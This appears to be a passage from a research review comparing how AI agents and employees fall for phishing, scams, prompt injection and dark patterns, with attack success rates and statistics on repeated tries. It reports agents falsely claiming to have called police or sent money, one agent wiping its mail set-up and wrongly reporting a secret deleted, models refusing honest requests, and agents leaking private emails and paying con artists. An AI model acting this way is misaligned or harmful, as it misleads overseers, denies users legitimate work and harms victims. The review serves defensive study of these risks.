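GPT-6 is the newest model in any of these tests and had the lowest attack success rate without extra rules. It also lost little money, an average of ¥67 per conversation, compared with ¥3,536 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.4 nearly matched GPT-6's rate in Chinese, but largely because it refused honest requests too, completing barely a quarter of them. Attack success rates should therefore be read alongside completion rates for honest requests.

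Like employees, the agents often failed to apply a rule they had been given. Their standard instructions required them to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel before acting, but on average they checked only about 15% of the claims they could have checked. The tax-agency employees who changed their passwords for a stranger also had a rule that would have stopped them if they had followed it.

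Attacks succeeded much more often in the harder scenarios, where the agent couldn't reach the relatives and the con artist knew far more about the victim, including medical records and past payments. The researchers conclude that being able to verify a story is the main defence. That is reasonable, but the test can't separate the effect of verification from the effect of the con artist's extra knowledge.

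Checking doesn't help if the attacker controls the answer. In the hardest scenarios, accomplices answered the agent's calls and messages and confirmed the story. In one conversation, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available channels, got a false confirmation from each, and sent $6,550 in six payments. Some tax employees made a similar mistake by asking a manager who knew only what the caller had said. In the supplier fraud, even a call to the number on file would not catch a thief who had taken over the supplier's phone line.

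GLM-5 was cautious about a suspicious link but not about a series of growing payments to a stranger. It answered the fake mother as if it were her son, driving to the hospital, and sent the hospital fees she asked for. In the same conversation, it declined to enter payment details on a page she linked to, explaining that hospitals don't handle insurance that way. Asking for a small sum first worked on many of the agents, because they seemed to judge each request separately without adding up the total.

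The results also depend on who writes the scam. When He and colleagues had language models write the scenarios, the best set succeeded against Qwen3-8B only 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for human-written ones. The model-written scams asked for unrealistic sums too early and referred to details that didn't exist. An agent that passes an automated test may therefore still fall for scams written by people.

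Adding planted commands to the conversation raised GPT-5.4's failure rate in Chinese from 18.1% to 68.8% but lowered Opus 4.6's from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the commands alerted Opus to the attack. A firm therefore can't judge how well a model resists con artists from its score on injection tests, or the reverse.

### Safety rules and practice against scams

He and colleagues tried two ways to make the agents safer. The simpler one added five rules to the agent's instructions, such as confirming the identity of anyone who asks for money. With these rules, GPT-5.4 resisted almost all manipulation in Chinese, but it still completed only 27.5% of honest requests. GLM-5's resistance improved less, but it checked 82.5% of the honest requests before completing them, up from 10%, and still completed 90%.

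The other approach was to train the small Qwen3-8B model on practice scams. GPT-5.4 invented the scams, tried them on the model and revised them based on the results. The model earned rewards for verifying claims and resisting pressure, and penalties for sending money or opening the password store. The training included honest requests so that the model couldn't score well by refusing everything. After five rounds, attacks on the model succeeded less than half as often as before in both languages, and it checked most honest requests before completing them. Its scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

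This is a much bigger improvement than any controlled trial of employee training has found. However, He and colleagues tested the model in the same simulated world it had practised in, and against the same con artist, GPT-5.4, although the scenarios were new. More practice also didn't keep lowering the attack success rate, which was 40% after five rounds and 45% after seven on a smaller set of tests.

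### Agents among real people

Simulations leave out the colleagues, shared channels and unfinished work that come with a real inbox. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, memory files and access to the chat service Discord, and let twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. Some agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and others on Claude Opus 4.6. The study gives no failure rates because it was designed to find out what could go wrong.

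The agents often did what strangers asked if it didn't look harmful. A researcher who didn't own Ash, one of the agents, complained to it about lost emails, accused it of breaching privacy, said time was running out and asked for a list to speed up the search. Ash supplied the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and then the full text of nine unrelated ones. Blame and urgency worked here, but the researcher also presented the request as help with a problem Ash was already trying to fix.

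Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from one of its owner's emails. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it with the number and bank account details included. A third turned down a suspicious request to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process. An employee could make either mistake, but one who had just refused to disclose a number would be unlikely to send it a moment later just because the new request didn't mention it.

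Varonis saw the same difference between requests that look dangerous and requests that look like work. Given security instructions, its agent immediately blocked a fake gift-card offer, but it sent an outsider the details of 247 business customers in response to a casual request for the week's customer list, supposedly for a presentation that someone was finishing at home. Both models Varonis used, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were vulnerable to this kind of story.

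Varonis concludes that agents are better than people at the technical side of phishing and worse at the social side. The technical claim is plausible for good models that know the official address. But Varonis overestimates people on the social side. It didn't test any people, and more than half of the employees at Twente who had received no warning handed an office key to a stranger.

Some attempts at manipulation also failed. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, the agents rejected a social-engineering attempt because they recognised the pattern. In another, an agent noticed that someone in a shared channel had changed their display name to the owner's, though the study still lists identity spoofing among the weaknesses it found. Recognising a familiar trick is useful, but it doesn't establish whether a message is genuine, and GPT-5.6's false alarms in Tan and colleagues' test suggest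 that agents may mistake honest but odd-looking messages for attacks.

### Problems that employees don't have

Agents sometimes report actions that they haven't taken. In He and colleagues' conversations, agents said they had called the police or sent money without using any tool to do it. Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in 160 Chinese conversations, and GPT-6 made 54. The added safety rules raised GLM-5's total from 187 to 221, while GPT-5.4's fell from 64 to 52. A person might tell a scammer the same lie to get rid of them, but a manager who reads an agent's claim that it has alerted the bank may assume that the bank is dealing with the fraud.

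Ash caused a similar problem, although no one had obviously tricked it. A researcher asked it to delete an email containing a secret. After a long exchange, it wiped its own mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone. But the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software.

Agents may also be unable to end a conversation, whereas an employee can hang up the phone. Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them, and one of them used this real mistake to demand more and more, saying each offer wasn't enough. Ash deleted the names from its memory files, showed what it had removed and finally agreed to leave the server. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but answered the next message anyway because its software gave it no way to mute a conversation.

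The guilt worked partly because the complaint was true, which made the demands look like ordinary requests to put things right. Ash still refused to delete its whole memory file, even when another agent argued that it should. But it spent over an hour promising to leave the server, then agreed to stay as soon as its owner said it could.

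## Giving people and agents the same test

Comparing failure rates for employees and agents can be misleading. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that people fall for simulated phishing about 9% to 20% of the time, while AI email agents can fail more than 97% of the time. But the human figures come from other researchers' studies, which used different emails, and the agents failed that often only under instructions optimised to make them fail. The figures don't show how the same people would have handled the agents' emails.

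Three studies avoid this problem by giving people and agents the same tasks. All three test dark patterns, which are interfaces designed to steer users into choices they didn't intend. A typical example is a checkout page where the box for an expensive extra is already ticked.

### A study where people did much better

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, created 700 web tasks, such as buying a bouquet for less than $30, each containing a dark pattern. They used AI to generate the websites for 600 tasks and saved copies of real websites for the other 100. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave them the same instructions and pages as the agents, without mentioning dark patterns.

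The dark patterns worked on people 31.0% of the time on the generated sites and 33.4% on the real ones. The six agents fell for them an average of 71% of the time on the generated sites and 66% on the real ones, so the paper's headline figure of over 70% is slightly too high for the real sites. OpenAI's o3 did best, at 59.6% and 55.0%, but still fell for dark patterns far more often than people did. The agents could do the shopping itself, since they completed nearly 99% or more of the generated tasks once the researchers had removed the dark patterns.

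The gap was widest for social proof, meaning claims about what other customers think or do. Such claims worked on people 17.7% of the time and on agents between 60% and 94%. The gap was narrowest for sneaking, where a site quietly adds a fee or an extra item. Sneaking worked on people 54.5% of the time, slightly more often than on o3.

Some of the agents' mistakes would have cost their users nothing. One agent chose an air fryer because the shop claimed to have almost halved its price, although the other one cost the same. It is worrying that the agent believed the shop so readily, but although agents were steered 70% of the time, their users would have lost money less often.

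Cuvin and colleagues also tried two defences on four of the agents. Adding definitions and examples of dark patterns to an agent's instructions lowered the average rate from 75% to 63%. Having a second model inspect each page and point out anything manipulative lowered it to 46%. The best result, 39% for GPT-5 with the second model, was still worse than the 31% for people, who had no help. One agent with the added instructions noticed that the site had preselected express shipping and remarked that it was a bit pricey, but still went looking for the checkout button.

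### Whether better models are easier to steer

Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were more susceptible to dark patterns. The patterns worked on the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model around 40% of the time and on the largest 74% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from about 38% to 71% as the researchers raised the limit on its reasoning from 256 tokens to 16,384.

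Much of this increase may only show that incompetent agents are hard to manipulate. The smallest Qwen model completed 12% of its tasks, and an agent that never reaches the checkout can't buy the unwanted extra. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that weaker agents often avoided a dark pattern by getting stuck or giving up. With the lowest reasoning limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash neither finished the task nor fell for the dark pattern in at least 45% of attempts.

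The rest of the Gemini result is harder to dismiss. At a middle limit of 2,048 reasoning tokens, the model rarely got stuck, and dark patterns worked on it 58% of the time. Raising the limit to 16,384 increased that to 71%, and the model completed fewer tasks. In one case, the model with a low limit closed a pop-up for an air fryer as marketing. With a higher limit, it also closed the pop-up, but its reasoning later raised the possibility that the promotion was a sign of a good product, and it bought the air fryer.

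Newer models seem to benefit from reasoning. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine simulated marketplaces that steered them with devices such as sponsored listings and late fees, and checked whether each agent bought the one product that best met the user's request. With little reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never bought that product in the simulated general store, while GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 51.7% of the time. With a lot of reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 90.0% of the time.

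That is a stricter measure than whether a dark pattern worked, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Li and colleagues also found that in 50 attempts with a catalogue of 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol never bought the best one, because it always stopped at the first of 88 pages of results. Most people would probably stop early too, but the researchers didn't test this. Still, the newest models aren't necessarily the easiest to steer.

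### A study where people and agents did equally well

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents and 29 people on live websites, including those of Amazon, Starbucks and *The New York Times*. A browser extension added one of 123 dark patterns to the pages as they loaded. Each person did 10 to 20 shopping tasks on a laptop in a university meeting room.

Dark patterns worked on people 32.5% of the time and on the agents between 31.7% and 37.6%. Three of the agents used Browser Use, a program that gives the model both a screenshot and a list of the page's elements. The other two, from OpenAI and Anthropic, saw only screenshots. These are the five kinds of dark pattern that worked most often, with the range across agents of each type:

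| Dark pattern | People | Browser Use agents | Screenshot-only agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 82.4% | 91.4–91.7% | 85.3–90.6% |
| Preselected options | 55.9% | 63.3–86.7% | 75.9–81.2% |
| Trick wording | 53.3% | 47.7–57.1% | 55.9–65.9% |
| Disguised adverts | 40.0% | 31.0–54.8% | 16.1% |
| Pop-up adverts | 13.8% | 0–6.9% | 34.5% |

The first three kinds fooled everyone, and all depend on the user not looking closely. People and agents mostly resisted the other four, which include making the user feel guilty for saying no. Participants said they had learned to close pop-ups by reflex and hardly read them, which works well unless the site has preselected the bad option.

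The two types of agent differed more from each other than from people in how they handled pop-ups and disguised adverts. Browser Use draws a box around each button it finds, so its agents could easily spot a faint close button on a pop-up. But the box around a disguised advert sometimes left out the small "Advertisement" label above it, and the agent mistook the advert for a real button.

When people were compared with an agent on a single kind of dark pattern, no difference was statistically significant. Each result rests on only about 30 attempts, so this is weak evidence that they are equally good at resisting dark patterns. On preselected options, people failed 31 percentage points less often than the agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that difference could well be real.

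### Why the two studies disagree

People did almost equally well in both studies, while the same models did about twice as badly in one as in the other. The table shows how often dark patterns worked:

| | Cuvin and colleagues, generated sites | Cuvin and colleagues, saved real sites | Guo and colleagues, live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% | 31.7% |
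| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 71.4% | 36.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 67.5% | 34.0% and 37.6% |

(Guo and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had adapted for using computers, and ran Claude Sonnet 4 in two different programs.)

The software around the models may explain part of this. In Cuvin and colleagues' study, the agent that used Browser Use did best, and three of Guo and colleagues' five agents used it too. But Cuvin and colleagues' Browser Use agent still fell for dark patterns more than half the time, so the choice of dark patterns probably matters more. Social proof is the clearest example. On the live sites, it was usually a line of text urging the user to accept an offer, with a "No, thanks" button nearby, and the agents nearly always declined. It worked on most agents in Cuvin and colleagues' tests, where it was meant to influence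 which option they chose and the shop's claims were often the only difference between two products.

Agents may therefore be about as good as people at turning down an offer they didn't ask for, but much worse at doubting what a website says about its own products. This fits both sets of results, though neither team tested it directly.

### How people and agents make the same mistake

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study that looked more closely at why people and agents fail. It tested six agents and 22 people on 16 websites built for the study, each with one dark pattern. People working alone fell for 28% of the dark patterns on average across the sites, close to the rate in the two larger studies. The agents made only one recorded attempt at each site, too few to give a reliable rate.

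People failed mostly because they skimmed the page or assumed a demand was normal. Several accepted an unnecessary registration form because so many websites have one. The agents sometimes saw the problem but left it alone because fixing it wasn't part of the task. One noted that the box for sharing the user's data was already ticked and concluded that it didn't need to do anything. When a site added a second copy of an item to the cart, 70% of people noticed and corrected it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate but checked out anyway.

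OpenAI's Operator, an agent built to use websites, did best. It avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. But asking only helps if the user gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues showed participants recordings of Operator and let them stop it whenever they disagreed. On the five sites where it had asked for confirmation, the share of participants who avoided the dark pattern ranged from 25% to 82%.

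The paper reports that supervising the agent helped people in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. People supervising the agent also noticed slightly fewer dark patterns than people working alone, because they watched the agent and ignored the rest of the page. An accounts clerk who approves an agent's payments could easily develop the same habit.

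### What a fair comparison requires

Ersoy and colleagues tested agents on TrickyArena, a set of four simulated websites, and found that a single dark pattern worked on them 41% of the time. The conference reviewers accepted the paper but objected that it had no human baseline, because the result would be less alarming if people did about as badly. Ersoy and colleagues agreed, but said they couldn't use a human rate from earlier research because those studies used different dark patterns, interfaces and situations. Comparing the 41% with a figure such as the 31% Cuvin and colleagues found for people would therefore prove very little.

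They argued that a proper baseline would require recruiting people who match the wider population in age, education, work and internet use. A firm choosing between an agent and an accounts clerk needs a narrower comparison with trained employees doing familiar work, which none of the three studies provides. Guo and colleagues' participants were well educated and had a median age of 25, while earlier research they cite found that older and less educated people were more susceptible. None of the participants had their own money at stake.

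The participants also mustn't suspect that they're being tested, or they will be more careful than usual. Guo and colleagues described their study as a simulated shopping experiment, and 25 of the 29 people believed the dark patterns came from the websites. Tang and colleagues also hid their purpose, but gave participants a questionnaire about manipulative design after every task. Many had probably guessed what the study was about by the later tasks, which could make people seem harder to manipulate than they are.

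People and agents need the same interface and the same ways out of a task. Using the same website does not guarantee the same interface, as Browser Use's boxes show. Agents also need the same chance to consult their user that they would have in practice. When OpenAI's agent asked for permission in Guo and colleagues' tests, another model automatically said yes. Tang and colleagues instead stopped the task when an agent asked for permission, and counted the request as protection. The same cautious behaviour could therefore count as a failure in one study and a success in the other.

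Researchers in other areas of AI often leave out details of how they tested people. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 tests of how well AI understands images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Developers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, should state the number of participants, how they were recruited, the participants' qualifications, and how the human test differed from the AI's. Similar rules would make studies of manipulation easier to compare.

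### No matched test of phishing yet

No study from 2026 seems to give people and agents the same phishing emails, scams or phone calls. Tan and colleagues could have sent their adapted emails to employees almost unchanged, but they report results only for agents. None of the three matched studies included a model more recent than GPT-5, which is over a year old, and it is unclear whether anyone has run newer models on DECEPTICON or SusBench.

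A test of dark patterns is a poor substitute for a test of phishing. Cuvin and colleagues exclude phishing from their definition because a dark pattern is part of the website the user meant to visit. The user can usually avoid it by reading carefully and choosing a different button, but that wouldn't help with the supplier's email. A person or agent that is good at spotting preselected boxes may be no better than others at checking who sent a request.

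*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test for agents, but it has no human baseline. The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops and investment schemes, and gave six models ordinary tasks on them. The models completed the harmful action, such as a payment, between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the time. Each site showed a sign of the fraud before that point. The researchers added this sign on about half of the sites, so real scams may be harder to spot.

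Small hints had a large effect on these agents, too. Adding a sentence to the user's request warning that some websites may be scams reduced the rate by 24 percentage points in the three models tested this way. When the researchers asked all six models directly whether a site was a scam, the models recognised 97% of the scams, including nearly all of those that had fooled them. Comparing warned employees with unwarned agents, or the reverse, would therefore badly skew the results.

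Like Tang and colleagues' agents, these agents often saw the problem and carried on. In 45% of the cases where a scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. It usually cited the user's request as justification, as if being told to book a rental also meant approving a deposit to a stranger. The agents were much more careful with passwords and card details than with payments. They gave away those details in 2% of the scams that asked for them, but made payments in 28% of the scams that asked for money. This suggests they would be vulnerable to the supplier fraud, where the thief needs no password and the agent already has instructions to pay.

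## Making human and agent failure rates comparable

In phishing tests by phone call or text message, a median of 2% of employees clicked a link, according to the figures from Verizon's 2026 report that Help Net Security quotes. Attackers also succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, as Anthropic reported in July. But a firm can't conclude from this that its staff and its agent are equally easy to manipulate, because the two tests differ in almost every way that matters:

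| | Employees (2%) | Opus 5 (2.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the target see the attack? | Not always | Yes |
| What counted as failure? | Clicking a link | A harmful action, such as leaking private data |
| What was the attack tuned to? | Usually nothing in particular | Other AI models |
| How many tries? | Usually one | 15 |
| Which filters were in place? | Usually none | No extra safeguards |

Seeing every attack and facing 15 of them made the agent's test harder to pass. Counting only harmful actions made it easier.

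### Exposure, harm and filters

The risk from a single attack has three parts:

chance of harm = chance of getting past the filters × chance that the target sees it × chance that a target who sees it takes the harmful action

In Hydari and colleagues' data, university staff opened about 350 of every 1,000 test emails delivered, clicked on 125 and entered a password in response to 30. The failure rate was therefore 3.0% per email delivered or 8.5% per email opened. Both rates are rough because the university recorded openings and passwords in only some of its campaigns.

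The 8.5% figure is the fairer one to compare with an agent's failure rate, because Anthropic chose browsing scenarios in which the agent always views the attack. But it overstates the everyday risk from staff, since unopened emails do no harm.

Converting click rates into harm rates is harder. At San Diego, Ho and colleagues counted only clicks, which averaged 12.7% per email. About a quarter of clicks led to someone entering a password at Hydari's university, while 73% led to a dangerous action at the company that Lain and colleagues studied. Applying those two shares to San Diego gives a harm rate between 3% and 9%. A firm with only click rates therefore can't tell whether its staff do better or worse than an agent with a 5% attack success rate.

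Filters are simpler to account for, as long as both failure rates include them or neither does. San Diego's security team let its test emails through the mail filter, so its failure rate is comparable to an agent's rate without safeguards. Probes cut successful attacks on Opus 5 in coding by about two-thirds, and warnings above suspicious emails reduced clicks at Lain's company by about the same proportion. To compare a protected agent with protected staff, a firm would also need to know what share of real phishing emails its mail filter stops, which none of these studies measured.

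No fixed factor can adjust failure rates for how well an attack is tuned to its target, because the gain from tuning depends on the target and on how hard the attacker works. Tailoring made people more than four times as likely to click in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, while longer training made Gray Swan's automated attacker more than 30 times as successful against Opus 5 in coding. The only fair approach is to compare human and agent failure rates under generic attacks and, separately, under tuned ones.

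The closest comparison between people and agents is how often they give a password to a fake page. When Ahmed and colleagues' agents were sorting an inbox, the two Claude models did this in 1.8% of cases, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 20.3%. The rate for university staff was 8.5%. In both tests, the researchers used ordinary phishing emails and counted the same action. But the emails were different, and the San Diego trial showed how much the choice of email affects the failure rate. So these figures don't establish a difference between the staff and Gemini, and even the gap between the staff and the Claude models could disappear with different emails.

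### Repeated tries

Suppose an attack works with probability p and each try is independent of the others. All k tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An employee who fails on 2% of tries has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 15 tries. Opus 5's 2% is its failure rate over 15 tries, so the employee's rate over the same number of tries is 13 times as high.

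The formula is only as good as the assumption of independence. The table compares its predictions with what happened, using the rates without extra safeguards for the Claude models:

| Target | Average rate per try | Tries | Predicted to fail at least once | Actually failed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% (11 of 129 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40) |
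| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% (1 of 14) |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| San Diego employees, clicks | 12.7% | 7.5 on average | 64% | 56% |
| Employees at Lain's company, clicks | 5.7% | 8 | 37% | 32% |

Every prediction is too high because some targets are much weaker than others. Attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 browsing scenarios, and roughly 48 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. If those successes had been spread at random, attackers would have broken about 40 scenarios. Instead, they broke only 11, succeeding repeatedly in those.

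The same thing happens when researchers calculate a single-try rate from the success rate over many tries. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a 20.0% success rate within 15 tries would imply 1.5% per try if the tries were independent, but the real rate was 3.1%. A single-try rate calculated this way is therefore a minimum.

A more realistic method lets the risk vary from target to target. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this for jailbreaks. They assume that the risk follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The expected share of targets that survive k tries is then:

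β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

Each factor is closer to 1 than the one before it, because targets that survive the early tries tend to be the strong ones. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict success rates after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

Fitting this curve to Opus 5's browsing results gives an α of about 0.024 and a β of about 0.62. The fitted curve predicts that attackers would break about 13% of the scenarios within 100 tries, whereas the simple formula predicts 98%. The 13% is only an illustration, because fitting the curve uses both data points and leaves none to test it. It also assumes that the attacks don't improve, so an attacker who learns from each failure could do much better.

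Feng and colleagues also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th. A ranking of attacks based on single tries may therefore not hold for an attacker who keeps trying, and the same could be true of a firm's ranking of agents.

### Who clicks again

San Diego's security team used ten different emails, but each employee received at most eight, one a month. If every email carried a 9.7% risk, 56% of people would click at least once in eight emails. Calculating with ten emails would wrongly give a risk of 7.9%. The actual click rate was 12.7%, so the clicks came from fewer people than they would have if everyone had been equally likely to click.

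More people clicked repeatedly than would be expected if everyone had been equally likely to click. In that case, about 24% would have clicked at least twice, 6% at least three times and 1% at least four times. Ho and colleagues report actual figures of 25.9%, 9.8% and 3.5%. Hydari and colleagues estimate that lasting differences between people may explain as much as 85–90% of the apparent tendency to keep clicking.

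Clicks were also clustered at the company Lain and colleagues studied, partly because of the experiment itself. Two-thirds of the participants saw warnings on the test emails and clicked much less than the rest. Allowing for the warnings lowers the predicted share of people who ever click from 37% to 35%, closer to the actual 32%.

People's failures therefore look much closer to independent than agents' failures do, but the tests differed in what they repeated. Employees got a different story each month, while attackers tried the same scenario on the same agent up to 200 times. If employees had received eight versions of one story, their failures would probably have clustered more too.

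Clustering also helps a firm only if the attacker is limited to one scenario. If a thief attacks ten different browsing tasks, chosen at random, once each, the simple formula works, and the chance of at least one success against Opus 5 is back to about 31%.

### A thousand employees and a thousand copies

If the thief with the fake bank details writes to 1,000 employees, and each has an independent 2% chance of making the change, about 20 of them will make it, and usually between 12 and 29. The chance that nobody does is practically zero.

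If the firm replaced these people with 1,000 copies of one agent, the average failure rate could stay at 2%, but the failures could all happen together. In the extreme case, an attack works on every copy or on none, so the thief has a 98% chance of getting nothing and a 2% chance of changing the account number 1,000 times. The expected number of failures is still 20, but the firm now faces a small chance of a disastrous loss instead of a steady, smaller one.

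That would be a good trade against a thief who needs only one success and has only one attack, but it gets worse as the thief tries new ones. After 35 unrelated attacks, the chance that at least one has worked, and so taken over every copy, is just over half. Anthropic warns that one text planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to pick the victims.

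Real copies fall between these extremes. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for agents, therefore runs each task several times and estimates how often all the runs succeed. Many winning attacks in the Gray Swan competition failed when researchers repeated them on the same model. An attack that works 40% of the time would take over about 400 of the 1,000 copies. Differences in the copies' instructions, tools and inboxes would also change that number.

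A firm can measure how often copies of its agent fail together by running each attack more than once. An attack that succeeds with probability p on each run succeeds on all k runs with probability p^k. *The Great Pretender* (2026) averages this quantity over many requests to measure how reliably jailbreaks work. Suppose attacks on two agents both succeed 2% of the time on average. Against the first agent, every attack works 2% of the time, so two runs of the same attack both succeed only 0.04% of the time. Against the second, 2% of the attacks work every time and the rest never do, so both runs succeed 2% of the time. A single attack could therefore compromise all 1,000 copies of the second agent at once, but not of the first.

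Employees' failures aren't fully independent either. A lure that suits the workplace raises everyone's risk, as San Diego's vacation-policy email did. But people differ enough to limit the damage. At San Diego, 44% of employees never clicked on a lure in eight months, and no email in these studies came close to fooling everyone.

Having a different model approve each payment helps less than it seems to. If each model failed 2% of the time, independently of the other, an attack would fool both 0.04% of the time. But in the Gray Swan competition, attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also beat each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. At those rates, an attack would fool both models 0.9% to 1.6% of the time, so the second check would stop at most about half of the attacks that fooled the first model. A second model much stronger than the first should do better.

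Once the firm discovers the attack, however, it can change the instructions or permissions of all 1,000 copies at once, whereas teaching 1,000 employees about a new scam takes time and, judging by the training trials, may not achieve much.

### Speed, volume and reporting

People take a median of 49 seconds to fall for phishing, according to DomainTools' *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024), a short summary of Verizon's report for that year. But people read their email at different times, which leaves time for a warning. At the reporting rates Lain and colleagues found, an email to 1,000 people would produce about nine reports in the first five minutes, early enough to protect anyone who hadn't opened it yet.

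Reporting also limits how many tries a thief gets. Suppose the thief writes to one employee at a time, each try succeeds with probability p, and the target reports a failed try with probability r. If the first report stops the thief for good, the chance of succeeding before then is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

With a success rate of 2% and the 9.4% reporting rate at Lain's company, this comes to 18%. If nobody reported the attempts, the thief would eventually succeed. The calculation understates the firm's risk, since a real thief could return with a new address and a new story. But it shows why the success rate after 200 tries is a poor measure of the risk to a firm that notices failed attacks.

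Reporting is concentrated in the same people even more than clicking is. If every participant had been equally likely to report each test email, 54% would have reported at least one of the eight. At most 29% did, according to Lain and colleagues' counts. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, people who had reported one test email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. A large mailing will almost certainly reach some of these habitual reporters, but a thief who writes only to the accounts clerk will probably miss them. A clerk who falls for the email is also unlikely to report it afterwards. At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, only 6% of employees who took a dangerous action and saw no training page reported the email immediately.

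A warning that would protect employees can come too late for agents. A thousand copies of an agent that monitor their inboxes continuously could all read the thief's email and change the account number before the first human report arrived. An agent that recognises the email as fraudulent but only archives it also gives the others no warning. A firm can fix this by having every copy send suspicious messages to the security team, which would help if the attack works on only some of them. But if every copy has the same weakness, none will report the attack, and the firm will have to rely on a check outside the model, such as a limit on how many suppliers' bank details can change in an hour.

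## Deciding whether human trustworthiness is a sensible benchmark

Suppose a firm finds that its AI accounts agent and its accounts clerks are equally likely to be tricked by a thief into changing a supplier's bank details. The firm must still decide whether that makes the agent safe enough to use. The clerks' failure rate is an attractive standard because the firm already accepts it. Several critics think it is the wrong standard for software, but some of their arguments rule out much less than they seem to.

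### Why compare an agent with an employee at all

If a firm won't let an agent process invoices because thieves can sometimes fool it, the work goes to a person whom thieves can also sometimes fool. The agent's failure rate therefore means little until the firm knows the person's. A San Diego health system kept working even though more than half of its staff clicked on a test phishing email within eight months.

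Employers also don't rely on every employee resisting every trick, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes the same approach to agents. OpenAI has found that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering. It gives an example that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email that poses as a follow-up to a meeting and hides a request for an employee's personal details among routine tasks. The email worked half the time in testing. Filters usually miss such emails because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

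OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie, and a few may make threats. The employer sets rules but expects someone to get round them, so its software caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to place the same controls on an agent as they would on a person in the same job. ChatGPT has one such control, which detects when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

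The analogy is a good argument for controls, but it can't be used to decide how often the worker may fail. A $100 cap limits the loss from one bad refund to $100, whether an employee or an agent approves it. The firm still needs the failure rate to estimate how many bad refunds to expect, and copies of one agent may all approve the same bad refund.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also sets a goal that users should be able to trust the company's browser agent like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend." By March 2026, OpenAI expected a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, though it said using one would not always be feasible or worth the cost. OpenAI attached no number to either statement, so nobody can check whether an agent has reached the goal.

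*Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations* (2026) takes the comparison furthest, proposing to use research on employees to predict how agents will fail. For example, an employee's role corresponds to the agent's standing instructions, and the organisation's culture to the model's alignment training. This is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but some of them are wrong. Agents skip verification rules much as employees do. However, people often blame urgency for their mistakes, while in Ahmed and colleagues' tests it made several agents more careful.

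### Whether a flaw in the software can be compared with a human weakness

The AI news site The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading. Its article *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the architecture of language models, which can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. Companies can train people, but only the developer can fix the model. The Decoder therefore thinks the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it's acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

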